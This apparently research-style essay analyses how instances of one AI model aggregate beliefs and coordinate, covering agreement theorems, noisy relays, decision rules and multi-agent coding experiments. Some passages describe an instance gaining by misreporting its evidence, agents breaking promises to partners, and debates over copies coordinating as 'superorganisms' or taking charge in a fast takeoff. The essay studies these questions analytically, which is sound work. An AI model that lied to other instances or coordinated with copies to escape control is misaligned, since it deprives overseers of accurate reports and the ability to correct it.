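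One response is to count confidence as well as answers. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that ends a discussion among seven agents early only if more than two thirds give the same answer and those agents hold more than 80% of the group's total confidence. The full method, which also chooses whom each agent should listen to, improved on the best earlier results by 2.23% on a mathematics benchmark and 3.95% on a general-knowledge benchmark. The rule can stop a hesitant majority from ending the discussion early, but it can't detect when copies are all confident in the same mistake. *TRACE* (2026) calls applying Aumann's theorem to such debates "a modeling assumption, not a theorem", and treats agreement between copies of one model as weak evidence.

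In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on one number when no number was correct and no agent preferred any particular value. The agents did not reliably agree even when all of them cooperated, and agreement became less likely as groups grew. In a similar task, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that standard consensus filters in the surrounding software can restore agreement when every agent hears from every other. On a larger scale, Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the August 2026 investigation by the evaluation organization METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 communicating agents joined one course of action.

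### Messages passed along with errors

In large systems, instances often receive summaries of other instances' summaries. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies a similar chain of relays, in which each step may turn a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. The listener is a perfect Bayesian that knows the length of the chains and can listen to as many independent chains as it likes.

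If the listener knows both error rates, it can learn the truth from enough chains, but the number it needs grows exponentially with their length. If each step has a 10% chance of error in each direction, the listener needs on the order of 90 chains of ten steps, or 650,000 chains of thirty.

The result changes if the listener is uncertain about the error rates. Suppose the message is whether a server has a fault, each chain has ten steps, and 55.4% of the messages that arrive report a fault. The listener should expect that percentage if there is a fault and relays make each kind of error 10% of the time at each step. But it should expect the same percentage if there is no fault and relays turn "no fault" into "fault" 12.4% of the time and "fault" into "no fault" 7.6% of the time. A listener who thinks both cases are possible can't tell them apart, and more chains only make the 55.4% estimate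 more precise. With thirty steps, the same problem arises even if the error rates in the second case are 10.02% and 9.98%.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that listeners with a common prior who are at different distances from the sources end up with different beliefs, even with unlimited sources. So a common prior and a great deal of communication are not enough for agreement when messages pass through unreliable relays. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, because the listeners' posteriors are not common knowledge.

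Developers can avoid much of this problem by having instances forward the original log instead of a summary. They can also send known messages through a chain to measure how often the messages change. Using copies of one model as relays might make the problem worse, because the copies may tend to make the same mistakes. Jackson and colleagues note that correlated errors make learning even harder.

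### Misreadings that spread

Instances may also tell each other how to interpret evidence. In *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026), every agent has a belief about which hypothesis is true and an interpretation of each hypothesis, meaning the probability it gives to each possible observation if that hypothesis is true. In every period, an agent takes weighted geometric means of the interpretations and beliefs of the agents it listens to, then updates on a private observation. The agents never check their interpretations against the data.

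Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that the agents' interpretations converge to a single one, which depends mostly on the most influential agents. The agents then become certain of whichever hypothesis best explains all their observations under that interpretation. The same group might have rejected that hypothesis if its members had shared only their beliefs.

Suppose some instances interpret the build logs correctly and others read them backwards, taking an alarming log as a sign that the build will succeed. The whole group ends up reading the logs correctly if the instances that started out right have more than half of the influence over the shared interpretation, and backwards if they have less than half. Sharing interpretations can do harm even when every instance begins with the right interpretation of its own data. For example, if two instances read logs from test machines that raise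 false alarms at different rates, a compromise between their interpretations may fit neither machine.

Copies that misread evidence in the same way can't correct each other however long they talk, because the weighted geometric mean of identical interpretations is the same interpretation. Pooling their evidence makes the error worse. Suppose twenty instances read independent logs about a build that is going to fail, and fifteen of the logs are alarming. Starting from a probability of 0.30, instances that read the logs correctly and pool them multiply the odds of failure by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and become practically certain of failure. Instances that read them backwards divide the odds by the same number and become practically certain of success. A single instance making this mistake with one alarming log would still have given failure a probability of 0.125.

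These copies have a common prior, have pooled all their evidence, and agree. Their mistake is in the prior, which includes their assumptions about what the logs mean, so exchanging messages among themselves will not reveal it, but outcomes would. After a few dozen failed builds that the group had called almost certain successes, its forecasts would clearly be miscalibrated, and a procedure like the one in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* would start to correct them. Where no outcomes are available, as in a one-off decision, a developer could add instances of a different model, which helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ.

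## Which aggregation results apply to instances of one model

When a developer runs several instances of one model, what each instance reads and what goal the developer gives it largely determine which aggregation result applies. The table covers five common arrangements and assumes that instances update by Bayes' rule, which real ones do only roughly.

| Arrangement | Beliefs | Goals | Result that applies | What it delivers |
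|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same context, different random samples | The same, until the sampled reasoning diverges | The same | None needed, since averaging identical functions changes nothing | One instance's judgment with some random error removed |
| Same goal, different evidence | Common prior, different posteriors | The same | Theory of teams | One joint rule that is best for every member |
| Different goals, same evidence | The same posteriors | Different | Harsanyi's theorem | A weighted sum of the goals, with the weights left open |
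| Different goals, different evidence | Common prior, different posteriors | Different | Mongin's impossibility, or Harsanyi's theorem if the instances pool their evidence or fix a joint rule at the planning stage | The same weighted sum, if something holds the members to it |
| Different roles or separate training | Different priors | The same or different | Linear pooling of priors if the goals are the same, otherwise Mongin's impossibility | With one goal, a single maximizer. With several, a choice between overruling unanimous members and letting the weights shift |

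### When the instances have one goal

Instances that read the same text have no separate evidence to combine. Averaging their answers removes some of the noise that sampling adds, but the gain is small because they share most of their errors, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found on Fermi problems.

Mongin's impossibility result does not apply to instances with the same utility function, even if different evidence has led them to posteriors as far apart as 0.5625 and 0.125. These instances are a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, and they can act as one expected-utility maximizer by choosing a decision rule before the evidence arrives.

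Identical utilities also give some protection if the copies don't quite have a common prior. In the earlier example of a team that must name one of two states and loses 1 if its members' answers differ, suppose A thinks the signals are right 70% of the time and B thinks 90%. Both value always naming the first state at 0.50. A values having each member follow its own signal at 0.07, and B values it at 0.63, so A prefers always naming the first state and B prefers following the signals. A group that averages the two priors values following the signals at 0.35 and chooses the first state. This overrules B, but it overrules no preference that A and B share.

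But B still has to go along with the choice. If A names the first state while B follows its own signal, A expects −0.15 and B expects −0.05, which is worse than under either rule. A common prior is therefore useful even to members with identical goals, because it leads them to want the same rule.

### When the goals differ

Suppose a developer gives two instances the same logs but tells one to ship quickly and the other to avoid failures. They have the same probabilities but different goals, which is the case Harsanyi's theorem covers. However, a goal in the context may also change an instance's probabilities. For example, notes about what a user wanted made some Claude models miss more errors in math solutions. A developer can reduce this risk by taking the probabilities from an instance that has not seen the goals.

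Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights on the goals open, and the members may care a great deal about which weights are chosen. Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn at least 60% into staples. They cannot both succeed, and each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a merged AI could pursue either the paperclip goal, with a 0.9 probability of success, or the staple goal, with a 0.8 probability. If it weights the goals equally, it makes paperclips every time, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss between the goals, which would give them expected utilities of 0.45 and 0.40. But an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of its two options.

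Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one. This does not contradict Harsanyi. With weights of 8/17 on paperclips and 9/17 on staples, the merged AI is indifferent between the two goals, so tossing a coin to choose between them is among its best options, but it need not choose the toss. The two AIs could instead toss the coin first and then build a machine with the winner's goal. Critch's machine can choose between policies at random in the same way. Two instances that both need the only test server tonight face the same problem on a small scale.

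If the instances also have different evidence, they can avoid Mongin's impossibility by agreeing on a decision rule before the evidence arrives. Suppose again that B is more cautious than A, and that a group that weights them equally values a working build at 7 and a failing one at −30. The group should ship only if the probability of failure is below about 0.19. That probability is 0.045 if both logs are reassuring and 0.30 if only one is. The best rule is therefore to ship only if both logs are reassuring. Before the logs arrive, this rule is worth about 3.56 to A and 0.83 to B, compared with 0 for always holding.

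Unlike a team's rule, this rule needs enforcement. If A's log is alarming, A would do better to report that it was reassuring, because the build would then ship whenever B's log was reassuring. A thinks the chance of this is about 0.47 and expects to gain 1 from shipping in that case, so A's expected gain is about 0.47 from lying and 0 from honesty. B has no reason to lie under this rule. Software that copies both logs into both contexts solves the problem, because A then has nothing to misreport. The instances then have the same posteriors, so Harsanyi's theorem applies again.

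Pooling evidence may not be enough for instances with different priors. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs one dollar, and each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Because their priors differ, each is 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects a value of 2.7. If they merge and average their priors, the merged AI gives each guess a probability of 0.45, values an attempt at 1.35 and tries neither, so they would refuse to merge.

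The two AIs in the example have different utility functions. Both value the contents at 3, but each counts them only if it gets them itself. The example therefore doesn't show that averaging priors can overrule members with identical goals. If the contents counted once, no matter who opened the safe, trying both combinations would be worth 2.7 to each AI, while saving both dollars would be worth 4. Both AIs would then agree with the merged AI that trying neither is better than trying both.

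When a role prompt causes the difference in priors, a developer can often remove it by running the same weights without the role. The instance without the role may not share a pessimistic reviewer's probability of 0.50, but it can still read the reviewer's arguments. Separately trained models have no shared neutral version to return to, so the developer has to decide how much weight each model's prior gets and, if their goals also differ, whether the group may overrule a unanimous preference.

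### Whether different users give instances different goals

A company may run thousands of instances with the same instruction to help the user, but the shared instruction does not by itself make them a team. The team theorems require identical utility functions, so the instances must rank all outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, in the same way.

Suppose instance A is booking a hotel for one user, instance B is booking for another, and only one room is left. If each instance's goal is to get the room for its own user, they rank the two outcomes in opposite orders, even though their instructions are identical, because "help my user" refers to a different user in each context. If each instance's goal were instead to get the room for whichever user needed it more, they would share one goal and could be a team.

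In the comments on *AI identity is not tied to its model*, a critic argues that context ordinarily has almost no effect on a model's values and changes only which actions will help the user. The post's author replies that a model that will support any religion or culture, depending on context, can end up in conflict with other copies of itself. Both could be right, since all the copies may be disposed to help their users, which gives them different goals whenever those users want incompatible things. Neither side offers an experiment in which copies serve users with conflicting interests.

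The difference usually has no consequences. If one instance edits an essay for one user and another fixes a spreadsheet for someone else, neither affects the other's user, so the instances have no joint decision to make. The difference matters when instances share something scarce, such as a budget, or negotiate with each other.

Wei Dai's 2019 post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* gives a more precise condition for a shared goal than being copies of one model. It describes a company whose workers are all AIs aligned with the intentions of its chief executive. Serving one person removes the conflicts between them. Copies of one model that serve different people would not meet this condition, though different models might if they served the same person.

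### From a group preference to joint action

The theorems show when a consistent group preference exists, but not that the members will act on it. Unless something outside the group coordinates them, each instance has to predict what the others will do. Shared weights make this easier when the instances also have the same text, because they then have the same probability distribution over actions. Each instance still samples separately, so their actions can differ.

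*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two agents each choose a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize only if they choose the same one. Two copies that spread their choices evenly would win 1% of the time. If both chose one particular number with probability 0.8, they would win at least 64% of the time, and if both always chose the same number, they would always win. Copies can therefore match without reasoning about each other.

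Similar logic applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two copies each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Either copy would get more by not cooperating, whatever the other did. But if both cooperate with the same probability r, each expects 1 + 3r − r², which is highest when r is 1. Oesterheld reports that some decision theorists argue from cases like this that an agent should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, because doing so makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality. Oesterheld argues that, to gain as much as possible, everyone who cooperates in this way should maximize the same impartially weighted sum of all their utility functions. This turns Harsanyi's description of a group into advice for each member. Whether the advice is sound depends on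 whether a player should take into account the correlation between the two choices when neither causes the other, which decision theorists dispute.

The same similarity is a disadvantage when copies need to act differently. If two instances have to edit different files and each independently chooses the first of two files with probability r, they choose different files with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most one half. The simplest solution is to number the instances and give them a rule for using the numbers. Each instance's number is then a small piece of private evidence, so the pair becomes a team with different evidence.

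Models show this asymmetry in experiments. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games played once, without messages, and told each instance that its partners ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone). Of the two models the researchers accessed through their developers' services, Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four of them, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma.

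Several smaller models did well in games that rewarded matching choices but scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded different choices. The two larger models did much better in the second kind. In a two-action game, copies with exactly the same information can't beat chance at choosing differently, so the larger models probably used some difference between the players, such as which one was the row player.

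Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the smaller models in games between two teams of two or three agents. With three possible actions, most scores were below the Nash benchmark. They left out the two larger models because of the cost, so it is unknown whether those models' success extends to teams. The experiments never paired a model with a different one, so a high score in the prisoner's dilemma may come from a general tendency to cooperate rather than from an instance's ability to predict its copies.

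Agents that can talk to each other can still fail to act jointly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same software. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The features were compatible, so the agents' goals did not conflict, but their changes tended to affect the same code. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller experiment, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

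Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures to see what had gone wrong:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An agent ignored work that its partner had clearly announced | 42% |
| An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| The agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving questions unanswered | 26% |

Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent's first message was a plan, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In the most common failure, an agent knew what its partner intended but worked as if the partner's code would not exist, which would puzzle someone who expected copies to understand each other easily. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate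 better.

Instances can also act together without any group preference. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents used results other agents had stored, without being told that the store was shared. When an agent saw another's entry in the list, it then read another agent's result in 213 of 215 simulated worlds, and in 280 of 286 in a separate replication. According to the paper, this does not establish an intention to coordinate, since each agent was working on its own task. The behavior also depended on agents having a habit of saving their results. Without a general instruction about workflow, three quarters of the GPT-6 Astra agents that had found the store empty never saved their own intermediate results, so other agents had nothing of theirs to use.

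### Expectations about coordination between copies

Several writers expect copies to coordinate much better than people do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that imitates a particular human brain. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, which its owner could test thoroughly. Different experiences might change those motives, but copies could agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by new copies of the saved version. Any number of copies with the same motives could then solve collective action problems without a legal system to enforce agreements. Shulman called groups whose members accept such deletion superorganisms, and thought competition would favor them. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied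 the argument to intelligent software in general.

The argument is about goals, and it relies on economic and evolutionary reasoning because there were no emulations to study. Part of it fits language models well, since developers routinely end a session and start a new instance from the same text, so both instances have the same starting point. Persistent memory removes that shared starting point, because each instance then carries its own history into the next session.

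Wei Dai's argument about economies of scale also concerns goals. A company's coordination costs grow faster than its number of employees, which eventually limits its size. Dai attributes many of those costs to differences in values, which lead people to conceal information and make monitoring necessary. If all the workers were AIs aligned with one person, these costs would almost disappear, and companies could grow much larger. But the agents in *CooperBench* had little reason to conceal anything or work against each other, and they still failed often. Shared goals remove one source of coordination costs but leave others, such as keeping track of what a partner has done. A companion post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, expects AIs to coordinate easily by combining their utility functions into one. The paperclip and staple example shows that they may have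 difficulty agreeing on how to combine them.

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He pointed out that evolution and human organizations have produced close agreement on values in small groups, such as teams, but much less in large ones. Copies that adapt to different tasks may also develop different values, and deleting them to prevent this would waste what they had learned. He thought that property rights and contracts could achieve most of the gains Shulman described. He conceded that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would coordinate somewhat more easily.

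Participants in the discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* disagree in much the same way. One suggests that in a very fast takeoff, AIs could coordinate well because they would be the same AI or close branches of it. Another asks what would happen if billions of software copies of the mathematician John von Neumann decided that they should be in charge. The reply is that the copies would not decide anything collectively. Most would end up working for whichever people had created them or worked most closely with them, because "I don't think it's trivial to cooperate even with a near-copy of yourself". Neither side cites evidence about actual copies.

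*The Artificial Self* (2026) predicts that AI systems will be unusually good at coordinating across instances. It also argues that an AI could consistently identify with its weights, its current conversation, its persona or a whole family of models. So copies need not see themselves as one being to coordinate well. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends the paper's experiments.

*AI identity is not tied to its model* reports that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to identify more with their contexts than with their weights. One agent, Pith, had moved from a Claude model to Kimi K2.5 and described the change as "waking up in a different body". The author infers that a sudden takeover by coordinated copies is less likely than he had thought. This evidence is anecdotal, and an agent may describe itself in the way it thinks its user wants. The memory-swapping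 experiment by Alisch and colleagues is stronger evidence that an instance's text matters, although it measured dispositions, not identity.

*Models differ in identity propensities* describes a more systematic test, in which researchers gave models a description of what they were and asked them to rate alternatives. Of the 13 models that started from a minimal description, 11 gave the highest rating to "Character", a stable pattern of dispositions. But in a separate test with 15 models, the weights and the character received almost identical average ratings, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale from −2 to 2. So whether models prefer to identify with a persona depends on how researchers ask. When assigned an identity other than the minimal one, models chose to keep it 75% to 96% of the time on average. The exception most relevant to superorganisms was GPT-5.2, which never chose to keep "Collective",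 an identity made up of all the instances running at once.

These ratings are stated preferences, and instructions can change them easily. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* found that models could prefer to keep an incoherent identity that a system prompt had given them. The ratings also do not measure probabilities or goals. Two instances that see themselves as separate can both want one user's build to succeed, and they would then meet the theory of teams' condition on goals, as the members of a rescue crew do.
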